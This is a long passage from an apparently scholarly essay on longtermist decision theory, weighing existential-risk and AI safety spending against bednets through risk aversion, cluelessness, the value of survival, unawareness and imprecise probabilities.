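People who dislike gambling with lives might expect risk aversion to favour bednets. In the theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak, a cautious person values outcomes normally but gives more weight to the worse ones. With two possible outcomes, the value of a gamble is

worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², for example, an even chance of saving 100 lives or nobody is worth only 25 lives. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this does not avoid recklessness. However small r(p) is, a large enough prize makes up for it, so Pascal's mugger only has to promise more.

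With existential risk, caution can even strengthen the case for acting on a tiny chance of success. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of survival, survival is certain to be good, and extinction is the worst outcome. Under the weighting r(p) = p², a small increase in the chance of survival counts for 1.8 times as much as in an ordinary expected value calculation. A cautious person gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

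The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2022 that caution could instead favour hastening extinction. His argument works only if happiness and suffering add up across all future people, survival carries some chance of a future with such vast suffering that it would be far worse than extinction, and it is right to use a risk-averse rule like Buchak's when choosing for others.

Suppose again, for example, that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of survival. If it survives, there is a 5 per cent chance of a vast happy future, a 1 per cent chance of an equally vast miserable one, and otherwise a future of negligible value by comparison. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point makes the happy future 0.05 percentage points more likely and the miserable one 0.01 percentage points more likely, which clearly increases expected value. With r(p) = p², however, the extra chance of the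 best outcome gets a weight of about 0.09 and the extra chance of the worst gets nearly 2. The added misery then counts for more than four times as much as the added happiness, so the cautious person should prefer a lower chance of survival.

The result depends on the numbers, and the same person would favour survival again if the chance of the miserable future were 0.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Risk aversion also does not make the far future irrelevant, since someone who hastened extinction to prevent misery in the distant future would still be acting for the sake of that future. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, cites Buchak and Pettigrew as showing that Buchak's theory can lead to longtermist conclusions.

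### Infinite stakes

The calculations so far assume that the stakes are finite. Schwitzgebel objects that nobody can be certain of this. If a donor gives nonzero credence both to her grant having infinitely good effects and to its having infinitely bad ones, its expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The same is true of a donation for bednets. If she rules out only the infinitely bad effects, she returns to the earlier problem that every action has infinite expected value.

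Schwitzgebel responds in the blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) that people may set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox or bad results, as they have done for most of history. This is reasonable advice for thought experiments about muggers and devils, but it is less useful to a donor who needs to know whether to set the theory aside when considering a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving 10¹⁴ lives.

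Tarsney and Wilkinson reply in a joint chapter that infinite totals need not prevent comparisons. One approach is to compare two outcomes place by place and add up the differences. If two universes each contain infinitely many happy people, and the only difference is that one has 10¹⁴ extra happy lives, then on this approach the universe with the extra lives is better by 10¹⁴ lives. They argue that there are reasonable prospects for extending the usual theories of value in such ways, and that many of the extensions still support longtermism.

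This works well if the universe is infinite whatever the donor does. It helps less if her own grant might have infinitely many good and bad effects, because the differences may then have no definite sum. A consistent fanatic cannot dismiss that possibility as too remote to matter, because Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite good above every guaranteed finite one. If the donor does dismiss it, she already treats some probabilities as too small to count, and has to explain why 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is not one of them.

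## Whether survival would make the long run better

Almost every calculation so far has assumed that human survival is good and estimated only how good. Uncertainty about the size of the benefit often raises the expected value, but uncertainty about whether survival would be good or bad overall does not tend to do so. Larger stakes magnify a slight expected benefit or a slight expected harm by the same factor.

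Suppose that humanity, if it survives, will have either a good future of value V or an equally bad one of value −V, and that extinction has a value of zero. If p is the credence that the future is good, raising the chance of survival by Δp has an expected value of

Δp × V × (2p − 1)

The table applies this to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. It treats the catastrophe as extinction and measures value in happy lives.

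| Credence that the future is good | Expected gain with 10¹⁴ future lives | Expected gain with 10¹⁸ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | −20 million | −200 billion |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 20 million | 200 billion |
| 90% | 800 million | 8 trillion |

The same $1 billion spent on bednets would save about 250,000 lives. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the programme's expected benefit to future people matches that at a credence of 50.0125 per cent that survival would make the long run better. At 49.9875 per cent, the programme does an equal amount of expected harm. Nobody can tell those two credences apart by introspection. The zero in the second row leaves out the eight billion people now alive, of whom the programme would save 80,000 in expectation, about a third as many as bednets.

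The figures in the table also depend on a bad future being as bad as a good one would be good. If it would instead be ten times as bad, survival has a positive expected value only when the credence in a good future is above about 91 per cent.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman gave doubts of this kind their modern form in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He argued against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends entirely on its consequences. Nobody can foresee most of an action's consequences. To adapt his example, a doctor who saved a pregnant woman many centuries ago may have saved an ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argued that the foreseeable good an action does gives a consequentialist very little reason to do it, because the unforeseeable effects are so much larger.

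Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts that these effects are large. If she stops to help an old lady across the road, she delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a delay of seconds can change which child. Everything that child and its descendants do then depends partly on the crossing. The good and bad effects probably won't balance out. When gains and losses of equal size occur at random, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number, so ten thousand of them leave a net effect roughly a hundred times the size of one.

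But Greaves denies that such effects should change the decision. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on does. We should give the two stories equal credence, so they cancel out in the expected value, and the decision should depend on the benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls this situation simple cluelessness.

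Greaves's reply relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, and without restrictions it is indeed inconsistent. If you know only that somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, the principle implies a one-half chance that the cover is red when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a much lower chance when you list every colour. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because we can't learn anything even from a medical trial without assumptions about what to believe beforehand. She admits that philosophers do not yet know how to state the restrictions.

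Complex cluelessness is harder to set aside. It arises when people have some reasons to expect one action's unforeseeable effects to be systematically better, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a donation for bednets. Saving children's lives changes the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be harmful. Health care funded from abroad might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. These arguments are not symmetrical, so a donor cannot assume that they cancel out. Greaves points out that no plausible principle requires a credence of one half whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive.

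*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (Yim 2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich 2025) keeps the distinction but loosens the definition. Friederich argues that exact symmetry does not hold even for the old lady, since helping her makes it more likely that Greaves will later befriend her or fall in love with her son. On his definition, cluelessness is simple when there is no reason to expect either action's unforeseeable effects to be substantially better.

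Friederich also explains why the two kinds of cluelessness feel so different. The link between the crossing and the dictator is what philosophers call sensitive causation, because almost any small change in circumstances would have broken it. Smoking causes cancer in people with many different lives and bodies, so that link is fairly insensitive. Complex cluelessness typically involves insensitive causes. People understand these causes well enough to give reasons for expecting particular effects, but several of the causes have opposing effects and nobody knows what the overall result will be.

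### Whether a policy lowers the risk

An effort to reduce existential risk can do harm in two ways. It may raise the risk, which makes Δp negative. Or it may lower the risk as intended, which makes the far future worse if V is negative. Evidence that settles the sign of Δp may leave the sign of V uncertain, and vice versa.

In a 2020 talk, Greaves suggested that donors troubled by complex cluelessness could turn to projects that aim at the long run from the start, such as preventing extinction. Friederich argues that this does not escape the problem and can make it worse. Research on using particles to reflect sunlight might help cool the planet, but politicians who see it as a substitute for cutting emissions might cut them less, and the particles would also alter rainfall. A country that gives up nuclear weapons may lose its ability to retaliate and so tempt an enemy to strike first. Experiments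 on dangerous pathogens can cause the pandemic that the researchers hope to prevent. A safety-minded company that tries to lead AI development may speed up the arrival of systems nobody knows how to control. Publicising a neglected danger can also give ideas to people who want to do harm.

Researchers can check bednets for side effects. GiveWell looked into insecticide resistance, damage to local markets, unequal treatment and the diversion of skilled workers, and judged that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. A similar check on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet would be difficult, because even a small trial might weaken people's resolve to cut emissions.

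Friederich still thinks there may be excellent ways to reduce existential risk. His argument shows that Δp has to be the expected reduction in risk minus any expected increase. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is a fifth of that amount. If the chances are 50.1 and 49.9 per cent, it is one five-hundredth of it. Assuming 10¹⁴ future lives, that would cut the AI programme's advantage over bednets from four thousand times to eight times. This is less of a problem for asteroid surveys, since a telescope cannot divert an asteroid towards Earth.

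Schwitzgebel uses a deliberately outrageous example to show how easily people can construct such arguments. Suppose an all-out nuclear war has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, it frightens the survivors so badly that existential risk falls from 2 per cent a century to 1.9 per cent for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving those hundred centuries is then

without the war: 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13.3 per cent

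with the war: 0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰ = 14.0 per cent

Schwitzgebel, who is not recommending a war, thinks it is as easy to put numbers on this story as on one about funding research on existential risk, and that people have no good way of judging between the two over a billion years.

The survivors' caution has to last about 5,000 years before it makes up for the initial 5 per cent risk. If their descendants stopped being cautious after a thousand years, humanity's chance of lasting the full 10,000 years would be 12.7 per cent, which is lower than it would be without the war. It is much harder to believe that people would stay cautious for 5,000 years than that a telescope will find an asteroid. Schwitzgebel himself agrees that a nuclear war would probably be bad over the next thousand years.

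### Whether a longer future would be better

In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, survival itself is the mistake. Suppose humanity is almost certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years and to damage the planet in the process. A year of life on Earth is worth X while humans and other species thrive together, X/100 if only the other species remain, and X/200 after the damage. Over a billion years, the totals are

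humans survive for now: 10⁴ × X + 10⁹ × X/200 ≈ 5 million X

humans die out peacefully: 10⁹ × X/100 = 10 million X

On these figures, the best outcome is for people to stop having children and leave the planet to dolphins and other animals that enjoy their lives.

The result reverses if humanity has more than about a 0.5 per cent chance of thriving for the whole billion years. Schwitzgebel answers that another species might thrive that long if humans died out. The descendants of dolphins or bonobos might become as intelligent as we are but more interested in play and less in conquest and technology, and so be less likely to destroy themselves. If their lives would be as good as ours, the result would reverse only if humanity's chance of thriving for a billion years were about half a percentage point higher than theirs, and nobody has evidence precise enough to establish that.

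Even if humanity never destroys itself, the future may not be good. Buhler (2025) lists questions that bear on whether survival is good in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, including whether people will stop farming animals in miserable conditions, whether they will spread wildlife to other planets, whether digital minds can suffer, and how likely cruel or reckless rulers are to gain control. There may also be considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Many animal welfare researchers think that most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. If they are right, spreading wildlife through space could add more suffering than any human population could offset. Natural selection may also have favoured pain and anxiety because they protect animals from danger, so there is no guarantee that evolved creatures will mostly be happy.

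The opposing case rests on past progress. People live longer than they used to, fewer children die of infectious disease, and many societies now extend moral concern to groups they once ignored. The preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) questions whether anyone can project such trends far enough. Even population and climate models rarely extend more than about a century ahead. Yet leading estimates of the value of survival assume that people will, on average, have good lives for 100 million to 10 billion years.

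The preprint distinguishes two degrees of ignorance. In strong axiological cluelessness, we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad, so we assign each a probability of one half and the future has an expected value of zero. In weak axiological cluelessness, we know a little, but our decisions should still allow for the uncertainty.

To test the strong form, *Axiological Cluelessness* returns to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion biosecurity programme, which removes 1 per cent of the biological risk. If the distant future has an expected value of zero, only people now alive count. Eight billion people with 50 years left to live would lose 4 × 10¹¹ life years in an extinction, compared with the 10¹⁶ in the original estimate. At the highest estimate of biological risk, 2 per cent a century, the cost per life year is

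$250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 0.01 × 4 × 10¹¹) = $3,125

At the lowest estimate, the cost is about $39 million. Even the lower cost figure is far above the health charities' $100, so the programme is less cost-effective than the charities in every case. The preprint's published costs are 99 times lower than these. They match its formula only if 0.99, the share of the risk that remains, is used instead of 0.01, the share that the programme removes.

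For the weak form, the model covers a hundred possible futures, ranging from one in which every life is good to one in which every life is bad. It starts with equal credence in each, then shifts credence evenly from the bad half to the good half. The preprint reports that a credence of 50.1 per cent in the good half is enough for the programme to beat health charities on most estimates of biological risk. With the correct figure for the share of risk removed, the required credence is about 81 per cent. On the 2 per cent estimate alone, 50.1 per cent is still enough. A donor who thinks biological risk is high can therefore be almost undecided about the future's value and still favour the programme, but on most of the estimates a donor would need to be fairly optimistic.

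The strong form's assumption that survival has zero expected value is harder to defend than the arithmetic that follows from it. The preprint argues that every utopia has an equally plausible dystopia. This treats the future like the case of helping an old lady across the road, where the unforeseeable good and bad effects cancel out. However, the arguments about animals, moral progress and digital minds differ in kind and do not come in matching pairs. The lack of reliable forecasts is a reason to distrust a credence of exactly 50 per cent as well as one of 70 per cent.

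### Letting survivors decide

People who are unsure whether survival is good may accept the option value argument, which holds that it is safest to survive and let wiser descendants decide. Extinction is permanent, whereas a civilisation that found it was doing more harm than good could choose not to settle space, or even to come to an end.

Buhler replies that the argument works only if later generations become more confident than we are about whether survival is good, and reach the right answer. The benefits of surviving in cases where survival is good must also outweigh the harm in cases where it is bad. These assumptions are judgements about the far future, so the argument does not avoid the original dispute.

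The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* objects that the people in the worst futures would be the least able to correct them. A cruel dictatorship, or an AI indifferent to suffering, would not deliberate carefully and then shut itself down. The post quotes several writers who share this doubt. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who think reducing extinction risk is good on balance, call the argument weak because most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious control. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that civilisations separated by astronomical distances might be unable to coordinate. Lukas Gloor thinks people overrate the argument but grants that it makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because later generations will know more.

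How much correction the argument needs depends on one's initial credence in a good future. Suppose good and bad futures are equally likely, with values of V and −V, and survivors would prevent a tenth of all the harm in the bad ones. Survival then has an expected value of 0.5V − 0.45V, or 0.05V, the same as if nobody corrected anything and the credence in a good future were 52.5 per cent. If V is enormous, that is more than enough for the argument. But if the initial credence is 40 per cent, survivors must prevent more than a third of the harm for survival to have positive expected value, and the objection is that most harm would occur where nobody could or would prevent it.

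Option value can therefore favor reducing existential risk when the possible good and bad futures otherwise balance out, but it is a much weaker reply to someone who expects the future to be bad. Even in the balanced case, the argument assumes that survivors would improve bad futures more than they would spoil good ones. A commenter on the post calls the possibility of spoiling good futures "option disvalue".

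### Good intentions and exact balance

Another reply is that people generally try to make things better. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that the expected value of survival depends mainly on extreme outcomes, and that agents who pursue morally good things are more likely than agents who pursue bad things. Very good futures are therefore more likely than very bad ones. This is a reason to doubt that every utopia has an equally likely dystopia, since hardly anybody wants a dystopia for its own sake.

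However, people can cause great harm without wanting it. Farmers who keep animals in terrible conditions do so to produce food cheaply. People may also have cruel aims, such as punishing outsiders harshly. The reply therefore works only if the good that people intend outweighs the harm they cause through indifference or bad values. Whether it does is a narrower question than whether the future will be good, but it is still part of the dispute.

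Buhler doubts that anyone's intuition can tell us whether survival would make the long run better. Natural selection favoured ancestors who judged food and rivals well, but it did not favour the ability to judge which actions would benefit the distant future. He concludes that people have no reason to trust their judgement on such matters. Human intuitions did not evolve to be accurate about stars either, but astronomers can correct theirs with observations, which nobody can yet do for judgements about life a million years from now. If Buhler is right, pessimists have no more reason to trust their judgement than optimists do.

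A defender of reducing extinction risk might accept all this but reply that, with so many considerations on each side, the probability of a good future is very unlikely to be exactly one half, and the table shows that a tiny departure is enough. Schwitzgebel concedes that a credence of 50.1 per cent would give longtermists some basis for their case. But the departure could just as well be to 49.9 per cent, and knowing that there probably is one does not help someone who cannot tell whether it is up or down.

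A person who suspends judgement also doesn't have to believe that the good and bad effects balance exactly. In the comments on his post, Buhler and a reader discuss two equally well-informed people who disagree about whether promoting longtermism does more good than harm. One puts the chance that it does at 53 per cent and the other at 45. The reader compares them to people who disagree before an election and thinks each can act on their own estimate. Buhler answers that some people have shown they can predict elections, but nobody has shown they can judge the total effects of an action until the end of time. He thinks the right credence is indeterminate, not 50 per cent. This leaves open what someone who suspends judgement should choose.

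### Improving the future instead of prolonging it

People who cannot decide whether survival is good can still try to improve the future survivors would have. Greaves and MacAskill use this point to defend work on AI. If a long-lasting civilisation will exist whether or not AI takes control, improving it is worthwhile even if having that civilisation would be worse than having none.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates the chance of avoiding catastrophe from the quality of the future if humanity avoids it. He supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and that the resulting future would be only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80 per cent of the missing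 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is thirty-six times as much. Raising the quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

MacAskill also notes that a world that somebody had to save from extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or governed. Its future will probably be worse than that of the average surviving world, so preventing its extinction is worth less than the average suggests.

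His essay concentrates on making good futures better, but the calculation also applies to bad ones. Suppose the future after survival would be worth −10 per cent of the best feasible one. With the same 80 per cent chance of survival, raising that value to −5 per cent would increase expected value by 4 percentage points, whereas removing the remaining extinction risk would reduce it by 2. Improving the future is therefore worthwhile whether survival is good or bad, so this reply, unlike the others, does not require a view on which it is.

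Trying to improve the future requires a view on which changes are improvements and whether they would last. MacAskill calls the difficulty of finding effective ways to do this the strongest argument against his position. To avoid committing to one idea of utopia, he favours aiming for a society with very low existential risk, many moral outlooks and thoughtful ways of making large decisions. Even that could backfire, for example if a society that kept its options open later fell under worse rulers than the ones it had avoided. Still, judging whether a permanent dictatorship would be worse than a free society is easier than judging whether the whole future would be better than no future.

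The reply also supports different projects. It gives donors a long-run reason to prevent lasting tyranny or influence the values of advanced AI, but not to track asteroids, because tracking them makes survival more likely but does little to improve the future that follows.

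## Outcomes nobody has thought of

The long-run future may depend more on outcomes nobody has thought of than on the possibilities raised in disputes about survival, such as miserable digital minds or a permanent dictatorship. Decision theorists call this problem unawareness. A person is unaware of an outcome if she has never conceived of it, and so cannot give it a probability or a value.

Being unaware of an outcome is different from thinking it improbable, but leaving an outcome out of an expected value calculation has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. An astronomer who puts the chance of a large impact this century at 1 in 1.5 million can include it by multiplying that probability by the harm the impact would do. Nobody in 1800 could have done this for engineered viruses, because nobody knew that viruses existed.

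People can also be aware of an outcome without knowing its details. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives the example of a takeover by misaligned AI. The AI might turn everything it can reach into paperclips, or it might leave humanity 1 per cent of the reachable universe. These futures differ enormously in value, but they count as one outcome in most calculations.

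Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem using the example of would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably not have thought of the benefits of science. They would therefore have missed the enormous value of bringing forward the scientific and industrial revolutions, and might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. People today know from such history that they haven't thought of every possible outcome either, which is called conscious unawareness.

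The example depends on the assumption that developing science earlier would have been good for the long run. But most of the existential risk in Ord's estimates comes from technologies that modern science made possible. Someone in 1300 who had foreseen everything up to the present day could still have been unsure whether to speed up science.

### A state for everything else

The standard way to model conscious unawareness is to add a catch-all state to the list of possibilities, meaning "something I have not conceived of". Let c be its probability. Let K be the advantage of acting over not acting if one of the known possibilities is true, and U the advantage if the catch-all is true. The overall advantage of acting is

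(1 − c) × K + c × U

For Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion AI programme, with 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, K is a billion lives. If c is 10 per cent, the programme does harm overall when U is below minus nine billion lives, which means that it raises the chance of extinction by more than 9 in 100,000 in the unforeseen cases. The programme's intended effect on the risk is so small that a small unintended effect can outweigh it.

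The philosopher Joe Roussos asked how anyone is supposed to choose U in a 2021 talk on unawareness and longtermism. People value a known outcome from its description, including how many people live in it and how well they live, but the catch-all has no description.

The probability of an unforeseen outcome is somewhat easier to estimate than its value. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson start from the puzzle that new possibilities always surprise people, yet people learn which situations tend to produce them. A team releasing a new organism into the wild should expect more surprises than a team resurfacing a road. Such experience helps people estimate how likely surprises are, but it may reveal little about whether they will be good or bad.

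Greaves and MacAskill compare unawareness to any other lack of information and do not think it requires a new method. A doctor might choose a different drug after seeing a test result, but her choice before seeing it can still be rational given what she knows. They also say a catch-all state can represent the possibilities people have missed. Describing part of that state more fully might change the expected values, but it would not make the earlier decision irrational.

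They add that their argument needs only a lower limit on how much good people can do for the far future, so a better project that nobody has thought of would only raise the figure. This does not account for the unknown effects of known projects. If funding AI safety could backfire in ways nobody has imagined, its estimated benefit is not a lower limit.

The comparison with missing information has a similar gap. The doctor knows what the test might show and how each result would affect the treatment. In his 2026 summary of his argument, DiGiovanni treats this knowledge as the main difference between uncertainty and unawareness, because an uncertain person can say which outcomes she is weighing. Greaves and MacAskill say their estimates are reasonable even after allowing for unawareness, but they do not give the catch-all a value or explain how to find one.

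### Why the missing outcomes may be decisive

Being unaware of some possible outcomes matters little in many everyday choices. A person with a headache has probably not thought of every effect of a pill, but the effects she missed seldom affect whether she should take it. Jim Buhler argued in an October 2025 essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that choices about the whole future are different. He uses the term "determinative unawareness" for cases in which an action's value depends mainly on possibilities the person has not conceived of or cannot grasp.

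His example is a donor considering a campaign to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The campaign's largest long-run effects might come from its influence on wars over resources or on which technologies later become permanent. The history of technology suggests that unforeseen harms may outweigh unforeseen benefits. But people may notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing, in which case the donor's list of foreseen effects is already too pessimistic. She has no principled way to weigh these reasons against each other, so her unawareness of some outcomes becomes a source of complex cluelessness.

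DiGiovanni develops the worry about lists into an argument from biased sampling. Suppose a donor knows of eight considerations in favour of a project and two against, all equally important. The donor could have this list whether the full set of considerations supports the project or counts against it. If people notice half of the considerations of each kind, there are sixteen in favour and four against. If they notice half of the favourable ones but only a tenth of the unfavourable ones, there are sixteen in favour and twenty against.

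Nobody knows whether people are more likely to overlook benefits or harms. Eagerness to act might make benefits easier to think of, while some kinds of risk aversion might make harms more noticeable. What people notice also depends on their interests, their reading and the people they talk to. DiGiovanni imagines a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds who realises that public sympathy for AI systems could help hostile ones take power. She has learned of a serious harm, and also that her earlier list had missed it. To infer anything from this about the rest of the catch-all, she would need to know how likely she was to notice each kind of consideration.

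One reply is that unknown benefits and harms cancel out. A commenter on *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026), which invited essays challenging DiGiovanni's argument, was willing to give genuine unknowns an expected value of zero and revise it as information came in. DiGiovanni answers that each discovery gives people evidence about what else they have missed, so the benefits and harms will not keep cancelling exactly.

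He is right that the value cannot stay at zero permanently, but it may stay close to zero. His conclusion requires that nobody can rule out harms large enough to reverse the verdict. This is a weak requirement for the AI programme, because if c is 10 per cent, an unforeseen rise in risk of about one in ten thousand would be enough.

DiGiovanni also works through an example about research on controlling AI systems. He assumes the research could lower the chance that hostile AI takes over and settles space by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1. It could lower the chance of the catch-all by up to 2.1 points, or raise it by up to 2.6. Given his ranges for the values of these futures, the research is better than inaction on some estimates and worse on others.

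He says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air", because he thinks nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. But ranges that include both large reductions and large increases in risk make a split verdict very likely. The example therefore assumes severe ignorance and shows what follows from it. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be overly pessimistic to insist that work on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Even if they are right, a project that is more likely to succeed than to backfire can still do harm on average if backfiring would do much more harm than succeeding would do good.

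### Learning from past surprises

In 2013, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed reasoning about unknown outcomes by induction. A decision-maker collects similar past decisions, checks how their unforeseen consequences turned out, and assumes the next decision will go much the same way. Suppose the unforeseen effects of a hundred earlier vaccination programmes reduced their benefits by 10 per cent on average, and rarely by more than 30 per cent. A health ministry could then reasonably take 10 per cent off the expected benefits of its next programme.

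This works because the hundred programmes are similar and their main effects are over. Nobody has a comparable set of decisions whose effects have run for a million years. A two-century record covers 0.02 per cent of that time and leaves out space settlement and digital minds, which account for most of the value in the largest estimates.

Past cases may still show which kinds of action do good even when people fail to foresee important developments. The writer Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or computers, but might have guessed that peace, wisdom and cooperative institutions would do good. These have helped since then, which is some evidence for promoting them now. However, they helped mostly by improving the lives of people on Earth, and the value of the far future may depend on very different things.

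Weak evidence may not be enough for the donor to tell whether a project does more good than harm. If her estimates of its value range from −100 to 100, and the historical record justifies adding 5 to each, they now range from −95 to 105. The project looks slightly better than before, but its value could still be negative or positive.

One entry in the 2026 competition treats some unawareness as unfinished thinking. People often have all the relevant facts and have not yet worked out what they imply. The chess program Stockfish has a similar problem, and it searches for longer when its preferred move keeps changing. Suppose V is the current estimate of an action's advantage and R is the average squared change to expect from further thought. If a person cannot predict the direction of her own changes of mind, the chance that more thought would reverse the sign of the estimate is at most

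1 ÷ (1 + V²/R)

This limit is 50 per cent when V equals the typical change (the square root of R) and 10 per cent when V is three times the typical change. A person who keeps thinking until new considerations hardly change her estimate can therefore become fairly confident that further thought would not reverse it.

The method does not cover undiscovered facts, and the medieval longtermists lacked facts as well as time to think. Chess programmers can test their stopping rules on millions of finished games, but someone estimating the value of the far future has to guess R from how often arguments have changed so far. If important considerations are still appearing regularly, R is large and the limit provides little reassurance.

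### If the models have missed three factors

Thorstad makes a similar inductive argument against published estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. He argues that if leading models needed his corrections for cumulative risk, background risk and population change, they probably omit other important factors too. He calls this model uncertainty and leaves readers to judge how large it is.

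His argument is aimed at longtermists who hope that work on existential risk avoids cluelessness because its target is clear. It is a good reason to expect further omissions, but less help in judging whether they would raise or lower the estimates. The omissions found so far are a biased sample. All three of Thorstad's corrections lower the estimates, but he was looking for errors that had inflated them. Critics of his own models have pointed to omissions that would raise them, such as the chance that humanity reaches lasting safety.

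Accounting for background risk alone raised the lowest biosecurity estimate 400-fold, from $0.125 to $50 per life year. The table shows how one more missing factor would change a project's expected value, depending on what that factor might do.

| What the missing factor might do | Expected value, as a multiple of the present estimate |
|---|---|
| Divide the value by 400, for certain | 0.0025 |
| Multiply it by 400 or divide it by 400, with equal probability | 200 |
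| Multiply it by 400 with a 1% chance, otherwise divide it by 400 | 4 |
| Reverse its sign with a 30% chance | 0.4 |
| Reverse its sign with a 70% chance | −0.4 |

If the missing factors affect only the size of the benefit, expecting more of them can raise the estimate instead of lowering it, just as doubts about the size of the future can. In this example, the expected value falls only if the chance of an upward correction is below about 1 in 400. A donor with a sceptical prior about how good any project can be would accept much less of that increase, but she would still have no general rule that omissions count against a project.

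Factors that might turn a benefit into a harm lower the estimate. A 30 per cent chance of a reversal would still leave the AI programme about 1,600 times as cost-effective as bednets, down from 4,000. The case for preferring the programme to bednets fails only if the donor cannot say whether the chance of a reversal is above or below one half. If she can only narrow it to between 30 and 70 per cent, the programme's expected effect could be anything from 400 million lives saved to 400 million lost. Choosing a number in the middle would hide that she does not know whether the programme helps.

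Thorstad's three factors do not by themselves show that people are in this position. They change how much good survival does, whereas DiGiovanni worries about unforeseen side effects that could make a project harmful.

### The same doubt about every alternative

If a donor counts all consequences equally, the possibility of outcomes nobody has thought of is no reason to prefer bednets to reducing existential risk. Bednets also change later populations, with effects that nobody has fully listed. Keeping the money has unknown effects too, since it will eventually pay for something else.

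DiGiovanni accepts this and concludes that impartial concern for all consequences gives no reason to prefer any action to any other, including doing nothing. He still thinks that what people do can matter, because honesty, compassion and other values can guide their choices.

Defenders of work on existential risk cannot restore their original ranking just by pointing out that the same doubt applies to every option. Unknown effects cancel out of a comparison only if both options share them, and preventing extinction changes the future in different ways from preventing malaria. Suppose the known effects of an AI programme save one billion more lives than those of bednets, and the unknown effects of each could be anything from five billion lives lost to five billion saved. Overall, the AI programme could then save anywhere from nine billion fewer lives than bednets to eleven billion more. This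 range is wider than it would be if only the AI programme had unknown effects.

Some philosophers doubt every step of DiGiovanni's argument more than they doubt that some actions are better than others, so they treat his conclusion as a sign that one of his premises is false. He replies that nobody can simply see which action has better total consequences, because that judgement requires weighing up too many consequences for intuition to be reliable.

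His reply is a stronger objection to confident claims about the next million years than to the belief that extinction would be terrible. Extinction would kill eight billion people, which is a strong reason to prevent it whatever happens in the far future. But on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, that reason alone does not make the AI programme better than bednets.

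## Choosing without precise probabilities

A donor who cannot narrow her estimates to a single number still has to decide what to do with her money. Philosophers and policy analysts have proposed several rules for choosing with imprecise credences, and these rules can lead to different choices in the same case.

Suppose the donor can fund one of two grants that cost the same. Grant A saves 200 lives for certain. Grant B affects the chance of human extinction, and 10¹⁶ future lives depend on humanity's survival. The evidence is consistent with anything from a 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion) increase in that chance to a 10⁻¹¹ (one in a hundred billion) decrease, so B's expected effect lies between 10,000 lives lost and 100,000 saved. B saves more lives in expectation than A if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, because 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 200.

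| Rule | What the donor compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | A's 200 lives with one estimate for B, such as 45,000 | B, on that estimate |
| Maximality | Both grants on every probability in the set | Either |
| Worst case | 200 lives saved with 10,000 lost | A |
| Bracketing | Only the effects whose direction she can judge | A |
| Robust satisficing | How much of the range leaves each grant good enough | Depends on what counts as good enough |

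### A single best guess

The simplest course is to pick the most reasonable number in the range and maximise expected value. If the donor treats every value in the range as equally likely, her estimate for B is 45,000 lives saved, 225 times as many as for A. If she instead considers only the two ends of the range, B is still better as long as she gives the favourable end a weight above about 9 per cent.

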